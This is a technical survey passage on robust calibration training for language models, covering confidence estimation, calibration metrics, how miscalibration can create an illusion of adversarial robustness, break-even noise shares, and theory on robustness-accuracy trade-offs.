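# Clean-data costs of robust calibration training for language models

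## Calibration, input noise and robust calibration training

Many systems attach a confidence to a language model's answer, which is the estimated probability that the answer is right. A person can use it to decide whether to check the answer, and a program can use it to decide whether to show the answer. Both uses depend on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are right.

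Calibration often gets worse when the input contains typos, odd grammar or irrelevant text, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found in *DisCal* (2026) for mathematics problems with misspelt words. One response is robust calibration training, in which developers deliberately damage the wording of questions and train the model, or a small calibrator attached to it, until its confidence matches its accuracy on the damaged text.

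Robust calibration training may cause a model to get more answers wrong on clean or nearly clean text, give too little confidence to right ones, or withhold answers it should have given. Most papers report how the trained system does on noisy input but not on clean input, so much of what we can say about these effects is inference.

### Where a confidence number comes from

The first source is the model's token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every candidate token, and researchers combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

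Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, a number between 0 and 1, or a phrase on a scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". This works with any model, but the stated confidence depends on how the request is worded. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), rewording the request for a confidence number changed the result more than rewording the request for the answer did (stability scores of 0.913 and 0.986, where higher means more stable).

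The last source is agreement between samples. The system asks the model the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and counts how often the answers agree. This method treats the model as a black box but requires several runs per question.

These sources can give very different confidence in the same answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a user's question about rolling a die, with "number" typed as "numbre" and "than" as "htan". The model's first answer, 25%, was correct, and its token probabilities gave a confidence of 0.9995. But across five attempts it answered 25% three times and 100% twice, so the agreement was only 0.60.

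### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M the number of bins, and |B_m| the number of answers in bin m. Papers commonly use ten bins. Three are enough to show the arithmetic, with 100 invented answers:

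| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.55 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.135, or 13.5%.

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose the fifty answers in the top bin had an average confidence of 0.72 and 46 of them were right. The gap would still be 0.20 and the ECE still 0.135, but the model would now be underconfident. The signed calibration gap (average confidence minus accuracy over all the answers) is +0.065 for the table and −0.135 for the altered version. The direction matters for any method that works by lowering confidence. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*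 (2025), attacks that lowered a Llama model's confidence appeared to reduce its ECE, probably because the model was already overconfident.

Papers in this area also often report the Brier score and AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

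None of these is a measure of accuracy, and accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a raw model to follow requests. Tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7% but also raised ECE by 13.1%. An improvement in calibration therefore doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

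### Clean input, benign noise and adversarial input

Consider one question written three ways.

- Clean: "A recipe for 4 people needs 300 grams of rice. How much rice do 6 people need?"
- Benign noise: "Recipe for 4 people need 300 gram of rice. How mcuh rice is needing 6 people?"
- Adversarial: "A recipe for 4 people needs 300 grams of rice. How much rice do 6 people need? Wikipedia claims the answer is 400 grams."

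The correct answer is 450 grams in all three versions. Clean input is the kind of text that developers tuned and tested the model on. Benign noise changes neither the meaning nor the correct answer, and nobody added it to fool the model. The third version contains a sentence meant to mislead. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, automatically generate such sentences to test how stable a model's answer is.

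"Clean" here means similar to the text the developers tuned the model on, and it isn't a judgement on the writer. A sentence from someone writing in a second language can be clear to a human reader and still differ from that text.

Researchers mostly generate benign noise artificially. Zhang and colleagues pick 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in a problem and change one character in each by deleting, inserting, substituting or swapping, leaving numbers unchanged. "Decides" may become "dcides" and "sprint" may become "s9rint". Some of these changes look like real typos. Others, such as a question mark replacing the first letter of "He", look like nothing a person would normally type, and none resembles the missing articles or unusual verb forms of a second-language writer. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on large collections of real user text to future work.

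Some kinds of benign noise also matter more than others. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing punctuation and capital letters changed ECE by no more than 0.05 on any model or dataset, but typos in 20% of characters flipped 17% of the smallest model's predictions on a dataset of sentence pairs. Keyboard typos also did the most damage of the three kinds of variation in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of 12,600 French inputs.

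Noise can also come from the system itself. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and pastes the passages it finds into the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the passage containing the answer and measured an average ECE of 0.093 over four question sets. With two irrelevant passages alongside, ECE was about 0.16. With two passages supporting a wrong answer, it was between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on their order. Irrelevant passages behave like benign noise and contradictory ones are closer to an attack, so a single average over both would not represent either kind.

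### How the training works

Most versions of robust calibration training share a loop:

1. Take a question with a known answer.
2. Make a perturbed copy that keeps the answer, for instance by adding typos or irrelevant text.
3. Run the model on the copy and record its answer and its confidence.
4. Score the answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and adjust the system to bring confidence closer to the score.

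The last step pulls each confidence towards 0 or 1, but over many questions it favours calibrated confidences. If the system cannot distinguish between a hundred answers and seventy of them are right, the single confidence that minimises the squared error is 0.70, the calibrated value.

What the fourth step adjusts is the main difference between methods. Zhang and colleagues freeze the model and fit a calibrator with only three numbers. For each noisy question they draw five answers and multiply the token-probability confidence by a factor g between 0 and 1:

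$$g = \sigma(-3.11\,H + 1.21\,S + 0.90)$$

S is the share of the five samples that gave the most common answer. H is the entropy of the five answers, which is 0 when they all agree and grows as they scatter. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the die question, S is 0.60 and H is 0.673, so g is 0.385 and the confidence falls from 0.9995 to about 0.385. The three numbers are fitted to one 7-billion-parameter model's outputs on noisy copies of school mathematics problems, then reused unchanged on other models and harder problems. Fitting takes seconds on one graphics processor and penalises the squared error, any wrong answer given higher confidence than a right one, and gaps within confidence bins.

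Jawad and Caragea also freeze the model, but they perturb the question at inference time. The model first answers the original question, then answers it again with a misleading sentence added for each of the other possible labels. The method records how often the answer flips and how far the confidence moves. A two-parameter curve, fitted on 200 held-out questions per task, converts that instability into a reduction in confidence, and the user still receives the original answer. This is related to robust calibration training but not strictly an instance of it, because the perturbed copies serve as probes and the goal is good confidence on the unperturbed question.

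Other developers change the model. Liu and colleagues build groups of passages with known kinds of noise, have the model write 16 responses per question, and discard responses that misjudge the passages. For each question, they keep the remaining response whose stated confidence is closest to the outcome, which leaves 1,945 examples out of 96,000 responses. They then fine-tune the model on these examples with LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The added matrices affect everything the model writes, including its answers. Training can also improve calibration without targeting confidence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, trained to give the same verdict on paraphrases of the same text. This training also reduced their ECE by up to 40%.

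| Method | Perturbation | What training adjusts | Can the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Typos in the question | Three numbers in a calibrator | No |
| Jawad and Caragea | Misleading sentences, added at answer time | Two numbers per task | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Irrelevant or contradictory passages | Matrices added to the model | Yes |
| *Guarding the Meaning* | Paraphrases | The guard model itself | Yes |

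Temperature scaling is a simpler way to calibrate a model and needs no perturbed text. It divides the model's output scores by one fitted number, which changes the model's confidence but not its top answer. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, temperatures fitted on the original French inputs also worked on the altered ones.

These papers illustrate the gap in reporting. Zhang and colleagues give results for their calibrator at noise levels from 10% to 30%, but their clean-text figures describe the model without it. Liu and colleagues use noise-free passages to diagnose untrained models, while their main results after training come from mixed or ordinarily retrieved passages. Jawad and Caragea are the exception, since they score the original questions. Their method reduced the average ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model across seven datasets from 26.3% to between 3.8% and 5.2%, depending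 on the style of misleading sentence. On one dataset where a Llama model already had an ECE of 2.8%, the method left it almost unchanged. These results are encouraging, but the method tunes its two numbers on original questions, so they don't show how a calibrator trained only on noisy questions would perform on clean ones.

### The three possible costs

Suppose that before robust training a system answers the clean rice question with "450 grams" and 90% confidence, and that 90% is about right for questions of this kind. Three things could go wrong after training.

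The system might answer "400 grams", a loss of accuracy that leads the user to cook too little rice. Training can cause this loss only if it changes the model or the choice of answer, so a calibrator on top of a frozen model avoids it. The other methods carry this risk. Liu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points for three of their models and a loss of about 5 points for the fourth. They measured these changes on noisy passages, so the figures are weak evidence about clean ones.

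The system might instead answer "450 grams" with a confidence of 40%. The answer is just as good, but the user now has reason to work it out by hand or look elsewhere. This is underconfidence, though establishing it takes a group of similar answers, most of them right and all with confidence near 40%. Freezing the model does not prevent it. With the published weights of Zhang and colleagues, the factor g peaks at about 0.89, when all five samples agree, so a clean question that the model never gets wrong would receive a confidence of at most 89%. This limit follows from the formula, and nobody has reported measuring it on clean text.

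Finally, the system might reply that it is not sure and give no figure, which is needless abstention. This can come from a learned habit of replying "I don't know", or from a rule that hides any answer below a chosen confidence. If the threshold were 50%, the rule would hide the right answer to the die question, because the model's confidence in it is only 0.385. Zhang and colleagues present the reduction to 0.385 as a success. They are right that a model should not be nearly certain when it is right in three samples out of five, but 0.385 is well below that rate.

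Describing abstention requires both coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy, its accuracy on those questions. Suppose a system answers 100 clean questions and gets 90 right. If training leads it to withhold 30 of those answers, 26 of which were right, its coverage drops to 70% and its selective accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. Selective accuracy alone would show a small improvement, even though users have lost 26 correct answers.

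In each case, the fair comparison is with a model that had the same training without the perturbations. Any fine-tuning can shift accuracy and confidence, so comparing with the original model would count all of that shift as an effect of the noise.

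## How to tell a real cost from a measurement artefact

Some drops in a clean-text score after robust training are real losses. Others disappear after one more fitting step or come only from a poor choice of comparison or metric. The same is true of gains on noisy text.

### A matched control

The matched control, which has the same training without the perturbations, should also use the same amount of data. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) shows how much the choice of control matters. The paper tunes Qwen 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with noise in 0% to 75% of the training instructions, then tests it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, at noise levels from 0% to 100%. The table gives accuracy in percent at the two extremes, for a model that answers directly and for one that writes out its reasoning first.

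| Version of the model | Direct, clean | Direct, noisy | Reasoning, clean | Reasoning, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 31.0 | 14.5 | 66.7 | 54.9 |
| Tuned on clean instructions | 50.5 | 43.2 | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| Tuned with 50% noise | 50.2 | 41.9 | 67.0 | 54.8 |

When the model answers directly, noisy tuning raises scores over the untuned model by 19 points on clean instructions and 27 on noisy ones, but nearly all of that gain comes from tuning of any kind. Noisy tuning scored 0.3 points lower than the clean-tuned control on clean instructions and 1.3 lower on noisy ones. When the model reasons first, comparing with the untuned model hides a benefit. Noisy tuning left the score on noisy instructions almost unchanged (54.8%, against 54.9% untuned), but clean tuning lowered it to 50.6%, so the noisy examples added 4.2 points.

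Differences of a few tenths of a point may also be due to chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audits models that choose among options and attach a probability to each. Brom notes that at an accuracy near 95%, a test of 2,000 items leaves an uncertainty of about one point either way. The audit therefore sets a margin of 2 points and calls one method no worse than another only if the 95% interval for the difference rules out a loss that large. An interval that merely contains zero counts as "no difference detected", not as proof that the methods are equal. In exploratory runs judged against this margin, training with typing noise raised accuracy on noisy text with no loss on clean text.

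### Accuracy, ECE and the signed gap

Accuracy and calibration should be reported separately, because a perturbation can change one and barely affect the other. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, typos flipped 17% of the smallest model's predictions and lowered its accuracy by 10 points. Its ECE rose by only 0.030 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.09), so a reader who saw only the ECE could not be sure that the typos had any effect. ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and Brom points out that it tends to be too high when the bins hold few answers.

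Studies should report the signed gap alongside ECE because the same level of confidence can be too high on one task and too low on another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in every condition. On a film catalogue, where 97% to 99% of recommendations were real entries, all four models were underconfident by at least 11 percentage points. On a Yelp catalogue, three were underconfident and one was overconfident.

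Average confidence can be misleading when reported without accuracy. In one test on the Yelp catalogue, a changed prompt raised a Llama model's average confidence from 75.4% to 85.6%, but its accuracy also rose, from 87.1% to 98.5%. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) went from −11.7 points to −12.9, so the model became slightly more underconfident.

### Costs that a temperature can remove

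Suppose a matched control answers 100 clean yes-or-no questions. It answers the 50 easy ones with 95% confidence and gets 45 right. It answers the 50 hard ones with 70% confidence and gets 30 right. The other rows of the table show hypothetical results of robust training.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accuracy | ECE | Signed gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95, 45 right | 0.70, 30 right | 75% | 0.075 | +0.075 | 0.70 |
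| Shifted | 0.75, 45 right | 0.55, 30 right | 75% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Flat | 0.75, 45 right | 0.75, 30 right | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Less accurate | 0.80, 40 right | 0.60, 30 right | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

The shifted model has the worst ECE, but its loss is the easiest to repair. Dividing its output scores by a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. A confidence of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1, which become 9 to 1, or 0.90. In the same way 0.55 becomes 0.60. Both figures now match the model's accuracy, so the ECE is 0. Accuracy is unaffected, and with only two options the order of the confidences doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same too. (With more options, a temperature can reorder the confidences a little.)

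The flat model has an ECE of 0, but its confidence no longer separates easy questions from hard ones. Someone with time to check half of the control's answers would pick the hard questions and find 20 of the 25 errors. With the flat model, they would have to pick at random and would find 12 or 13 on average. Temperature scaling cannot restore this difference, because it maps equal confidences to equal confidences. It also cannot correct the five extra errors made by the less accurate model, which has an ECE of 0 too.

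Real results include a case close to the flat model. *Calibration Is Not Enough* compares ten ways of estimating confidence, with results averaged over 11 language models. On a set of science questions, a score computed from the model's internal attention weights had the lowest ECE (0.02) but also the lowest AUROC (0.55), barely better than chance.

The same results show the limits of refitting. Platt scaling, which fits a scale and a shift to the confidence, reduced the ECE of token-probability confidence from 0.39 to 0.28 on one set of factual questions, while the AUROC stayed at 0.84. On the science questions, it slightly increased the ECE, from 0.08 to 0.10, and again left the AUROC unchanged.

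A model can also have a low ECE because it relies on shortcuts that fail when the text changes. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) fine-tuned five small models on eight classification tasks and counted predictions that relied on shortcuts, meaning words that were statistically tied to a label and also dominated the model's decision. On a grammar-judgement task, BERT had half the ECE of the newer DeBERTa (0.11 against 0.22) but relied on shortcuts more often (67% of predictions against 54%). Bihani and Rayz see a general pattern of lower ECE accompanying more shortcut use, but they tested only five models, and when classifying questions by type, BERT had both the most shortcuts and by far the worst ECE.

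Noise can accidentally improve a calibration score by breaking a shortcut the model relies on. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, typos lowered the ECE for yes-or-no questions on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that judge sentence pairs by their shared words. The paper's explanation is that misspelt words no longer matched, but the fall was only 0.014 and could be chance. When the same data was presented as multiple-choice questions, ECE rose by 0.069 and accuracy fell by 13 points.

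Refitting the temperature is not always possible. Brom tested a commercial model whose interface rounds each probability to the nearest hundredth. Roughly 75% of the time, one option had a probability of 1, which no temperature can change. A single temperature also applies to every input, so raising confidence on clean text raises it on noisy text too, where the training had lowered it for good reason. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator has an 89% ceiling, and rescaling its confidences to lift that ceiling on clean questions would also lift confidence on every noisy question where the five samples agree.

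A fair test fits one temperature for the control and another for the robustly trained model, both on held-out clean text, and then reports each model's clean and noisy scores at its fitted temperature. If the robustly trained model still scores worse on clean text, the developer cannot easily remove that gap. If its gain on noisy text disappears, the gain was probably only a shift in confidence.

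### Stability and sensitivity

AUROC catches a model that gives every question the same confidence, but it can miss one that ignores its own answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* therefore adds three scores, none of which needs to know the right answer:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence when the prompt changes wording and the answer keeps its meaning.
- Stability is the same calculation over sampled answers that mean the same thing, with the prompt fixed.
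- Sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

For sensitivity, the method samples ten answers per question, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group L and the smallest group S. If D is the average absolute difference in confidence between answers from two groups, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|D(L_i, S_i) - D(L_i, L_i)\bigr|$$

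Suppose eight of ten sampled answers to a question are "Paris" and two are "London". The question contributes 0.4 if every "Paris" has confidence 0.9 and every "London" has 0.5, and 0 if all ten have confidence 0.9.

The paper simulates 100,000 questions with ten answers each, where each question's chance of a right answer is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An estimator that reports this chance for every answer to the question, regardless of the answer, has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Both look good, but its sensitivity is 0.

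Real methods have some of the same weakness. On the earlier science and factual questions, all ten methods scored at least 0.89 for robustness and stability, but none scored above 0.25 for sensitivity. One method trains a small classifier on the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model has answered. Its sensitivity was 0.00 on both sets, with ECEs of 0.06 and 0.08. A similar classifier that uses the state at the end of the answer had sensitivities of 0.21 and 0.10 and a better AUROC, but roughly double the ECE. Platt scaling did not change AUROC, but it cut the sensitivity of token-probability confidence from 0.17 to 0.04 on one set and from 0.20 to 0.04 on the other, because it moved the confidences closer together.

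Robust calibration training on noisy copies rewards confidence that stays accurate when the wording changes. A calibrator could achieve some of that by relying less on the text, including the answer, but this is a guess that the study doesn't test. The study rewords only the instruction ("answer the question" becomes "provide an answer to the question"), not the question itself. It also leaves out methods based on agreement between samples, which Zhang and colleagues' calibrator uses. Still, the same scores would work on misspelt questions, and a fall in sensitivity on clean text after training would be a cost that ECE might not show.

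### The illusion of robustness

Gains on noisy text need the same scrutiny as losses on clean text. For example, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) examines automated attacks on text classifiers. A typical attack changes a word or a few characters, measures the change in the classifier's confidence, keeps the changes that reduce it most, and repeats until the prediction flips. If the confidence hardly moves, the attack has no signal for choosing which changes to keep.

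Their main experiments use DeBERTa, with about 110 million parameters, fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. It was right on 88.96% of clean reviews, with an average confidence of 97%. DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, reduced its accuracy to 20.11%, and TextFooler, which swaps words, reduced it to 17.82%. The researchers then changed only one thing, dividing the model's output scores by a very small temperature, which raised average confidence to 99.98%. This left the prediction for any given text unchanged, so clean accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy under the two attacks rose to 65.60% and 54.35%. A very large temperature, which lowered confidence to 50%, also appeared to help, though less (32.18% under DeepWordBug).

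Training can also make a model overconfident by accident. A model trained with DDi, a published defence that uses adversarial examples, had 66.73% accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack and an average confidence of 99.97%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, a step in DDi that rescales each training update to a fixed size. When they added this step to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, accuracy under the same attack was 59.10%.

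To show that the apparent robustness was an illusion, they fitted a temperature on labelled clean reviews, attacked a rescaled copy of the model, and tested the resulting texts on the original. Accuracy under DeepWordBug fell to 21.64% for the deliberately overconfident model and 22.89% for DDi, close to the undefended model's 20.11%. The fit failed on the underconfident model, whose confidence stayed at 50%, so they had to search directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective, which lowered accuracy to 21.98%. More ordinary defences kept their smaller gains. A model trained on extra DeepWordBug examples scored 37.43% without temperature fitting and 37.45% with it.

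Attacks begin by ranking the words in a text by how much they influence the model's confidence. The ordinary and overconfident models make identical predictions, but the correlation between their word rankings was only 0.28 under one attack and 0.29 under another.

Their calibration figures are less convincing than their attack results. They report an ECE of 48.8% for the ordinary model, but with 97% average confidence and 89% accuracy, the usual formula cannot give more than about 14%. The signed gaps, calculated from their averages as confidence minus accuracy, are a safer guide. These gaps are about +8 points for the ordinary model, +11 for the overconfident one and −39 for the underconfident one.

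These 2024 experiments used small classifiers, and Raina and colleagues leave large generative models to later work. The illusion also depends on an attack that uses the model's confidence to guide its search. Random typos, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' tests, involve no search, so flat confidence cannot inflate accuracy on them in this way.

### The break-even noise share

Once the clean loss and the noisy gain are trustworthy, they can be weighed against each other. Let c be the accuracy lost on clean input, g the accuracy gained on noisy input, and π the share of inputs in real use that are noisy. Over all inputs, training changes accuracy by

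$$\Delta = \pi g - (1-\pi)c$$

This is positive when

$$\pi > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

If accuracy falls 1 point on clean questions and rises 9 points on noisy ones, the system breaks even when 10% of questions are noisy. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 of them noisy, it loses 9 right answers on the 900 clean questions and gains 9 on the noisy ones. If only 50 are noisy, it loses 9.5 and gains 4.5, so users as a whole are worse off. The comparison should use the share of noisy questions in real use, which may be very different from the share in the training data.

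Raina and colleagues report both columns, so we can apply the formula to their film-review results. Losses and gains are in percentage points, relative to the ordinary model.

| Training method | Test attack | Clean loss | Gain under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra DeepWordBug examples | DeepWordBug | 1.84 | 17.32 | 9.6% |
| Extra DeepWordBug examples | TextFooler | 1.84 | 4.54 | 28.8% |
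| DDi, before the refit | DeepWordBug | 1.06 | 46.62 | 2.2% |
| DDi, after the refit | DeepWordBug | 1.06 | 2.78 | 27.6% |

The illusion of robustness made DDi look worthwhile if one input in 45 was attacked. The refit raises this break-even share to more than one in four, and even that is uncertain because the remaining gain is smaller than the reported spread of ±3.38. The first two rows show the same model under different attacks, so a break-even share holds only for noise like that in the test. These shares also refer to deliberate attacks, which do far more damage than everyday typos.

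*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* reports results closer to benign noise. When the model reasoned first, tuning with 25% noise lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on clean instructions and raised it by 1.8 on fully noisy ones, so the break-even share of noisy instructions is about 5%. Tuning with 50% noise did not lower clean accuracy, so it was worthwhile at any share. For direct answers, it lowered accuracy on both kinds of input, so no share of noise could justify it. The results also support the formula's assumption that a mixture behaves like a weighted average, because the clean-tuned model's accuracy when reasoning first fell almost in a straight line as test noise rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points (66.8, 62.7, 58.7, 54.3 and 50.6).

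Small errors in c matter a good deal when the gain is small. A study that uses a 2-point margin, like Brom's, could miss a true loss of 1.5 points. If the gain on noisy text were 3 points, the break-even share would then be 33% instead of zero. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake on a clean question does twice as much harm as one on a noisy question, c counts double, and the break-even share in the first example rises from 10% to 2/11, or 18%.

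The formula works for accuracy and the Brier score, which average over inputs, but not for ECE. Suppose a system gives every answer 80% confidence and is right on 90% of clean questions and 70% of noisy ones. Its ECE is 0.10 on each group. In an equal mixture it is right 80% of the time, so its ECE and signed gap are both 0, even though it is underconfident on clean questions and overconfident on noisy ones. A calibration score from mixed text can therefore hide a clean-data cost completely.

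## Loss of accuracy on clean text

The clean loss c in the break-even formula is a measured quantity. Several researchers argue that c must be above zero, because a model cannot both be as accurate as possible on clean input and withstand noise. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers under deliberate attack, so it applies only partly to language models given text with typos.

### Why a loss might be unavoidable

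The argument grew out of adversarial training, which finds the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the changed image. Classifiers trained this way withstood attacks better but often made more mistakes on clean images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into its error on clean inputs and its boundary error, the share of inputs that it gets right but that a small change would flip. If a classifier gets 10% of clean images wrong and an attacker can flip another 25%, its error under attack is 35%. The paper's training method, TRADES, penalises both parts and lets the developer trade one off against the other.

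The sum alone doesn't make a loss unavoidable, since a classifier could reduce its boundary error and leave its clean error unchanged. The argument needs at least one further premise:

1. Some perturbations change the right answer, so a model that learns to ignore them will make mistakes.
2. Data and capacity are limited, so fitting noisy copies leaves less for clean inputs.
3. Robust training fits rare examples less well, and clean test sets contain rare examples too.

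### Perturbations that change the right answer

Changing one letter turns "The heater is now safe to use", labeled "safe", into "The heater is not safe to use". Robust training keeps the original label, so the altered sentence teaches the model to answer "safe" when the text reads "not safe". A model that learns this will get some clean sentences wrong.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable in an invented task. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features that lean only slightly towards it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is barely better than a coin toss, but the average of all of them gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An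 attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 makes that average lean just as far the wrong way, so a classifier that relies on it is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot disguise it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, about 5 points below the weak-feature average on clean inputs. With these numbers, any classifier that reaches 99% on clean inputs gets at most 19% under attack, even with unlimited data.

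The proof depends on an attacker who shifts all the weak features in the same direction. If each one moved by 0.06 in a random direction, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the averaging classifier would still be right 99.9% of the time. Typos are closer to these random shifts than to a coordinated attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images don't resemble the invented task either. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label, taking the largest difference in any single pixel as the distance. On three standard datasets, the smallest distance was about 3 to 7 times the change that researchers usually allow an attacker, and on a fourth it was 36 times. (They first set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.)

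When classes are this far apart, a simple rule is both accurate and robust. Suppose that every cat image is at least 2r from every dog image, and that the classifier picks the class with the closest member. If an attacker moves a cat image by less than r, it is still less than r from a cat and more than r from every dog, so the classifier still answers "cat". The rule requires knowing every possible cat and dog image, so the proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but not how to train one. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, robust training methods fitted the training images much better than new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap and improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. They therefore attribute the trade-off to current methods rather than to the data.

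Text lacks this separation, because sentences with opposite labels can differ by one letter, as the heater example shows. A random typo will rarely change the label, but how often it does depends on the task. Noise usually doesn't change the answer to a school mathematics problem if it leaves the numbers alone, as it does in the tests of the calibrator DisCal. If the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, almost any typo could change the right answer.

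*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) uses automated attacks to alter the instructions given to a model. Replacing words reduced accuracy more than twice as much as editing characters, and it changed the meaning of the instruction more. For both kinds of attack, larger changes in meaning tended to cause larger drops in accuracy. Some of these failures may therefore be reasonable responses to a different instruction, and training a model to ignore such changes is likely to reduce its accuracy elsewhere.

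### Limited data and capacity

Clean accuracy can fall even when every perturbed copy has the right label and a perfect model exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a model that outputs a weighted sum of three features. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the true answer is the first feature plus the third, so the correct weights are 1, 0 and 1.

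The only training example contains just the third feature. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the smallest, which are 0, 0 and 1. Adding a correctly labelled example in which the first and second features both equal 1 changes the smallest fitting weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 1. This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 and the second further from its true value of 0. If the second feature varies much more than the first in ordinary inputs, the change increases the overall error. With a variance of 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

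The loss arises because two examples cannot determine three weights. Enough varied examples would determine them all, and Raghunathan and colleagues found on photographs that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the labelled data grew. They are more sceptical that limited capacity causes the loss, since large neural networks can fit even random labels and so should have room for both clean and noisy inputs. Capacity could still matter for a small add-on, such as LoRA's matrices.

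Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary model learns from the clean labelled data and then labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. The robust model trains on both sets, in clean and perturbed form. The ordinary model's labels keep the robust model from drifting too far on clean inputs. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The self-training rows use 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

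| Training | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Robust self-training lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points compared with an ordinary model trained on the same extra images. Compared with an ordinary model trained without those images, it appears to cut the loss from 7.9 points to 3.4, but that comparison ignores the accuracy the images add to ordinary training.

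Clean accuracy depends as much on the kind of perturbation as on the remedy. When the same researchers trained on randomly rotated and shifted photographs, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% without extra images. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially of handwritten digits. In these cases the perturbed copies probably acted as extra data. Training on typos like those real users make could help a language model in the same way.

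### Rare examples

A classifier can learn a common kind of cat from thousands of photographs, but it has to memorise a rare kind from one or two. During training, a rare cat is hard to tell apart from a mislabelled dog, because both have labels that differ from those of similar images. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found that robust training tends to fit neither kind of example.

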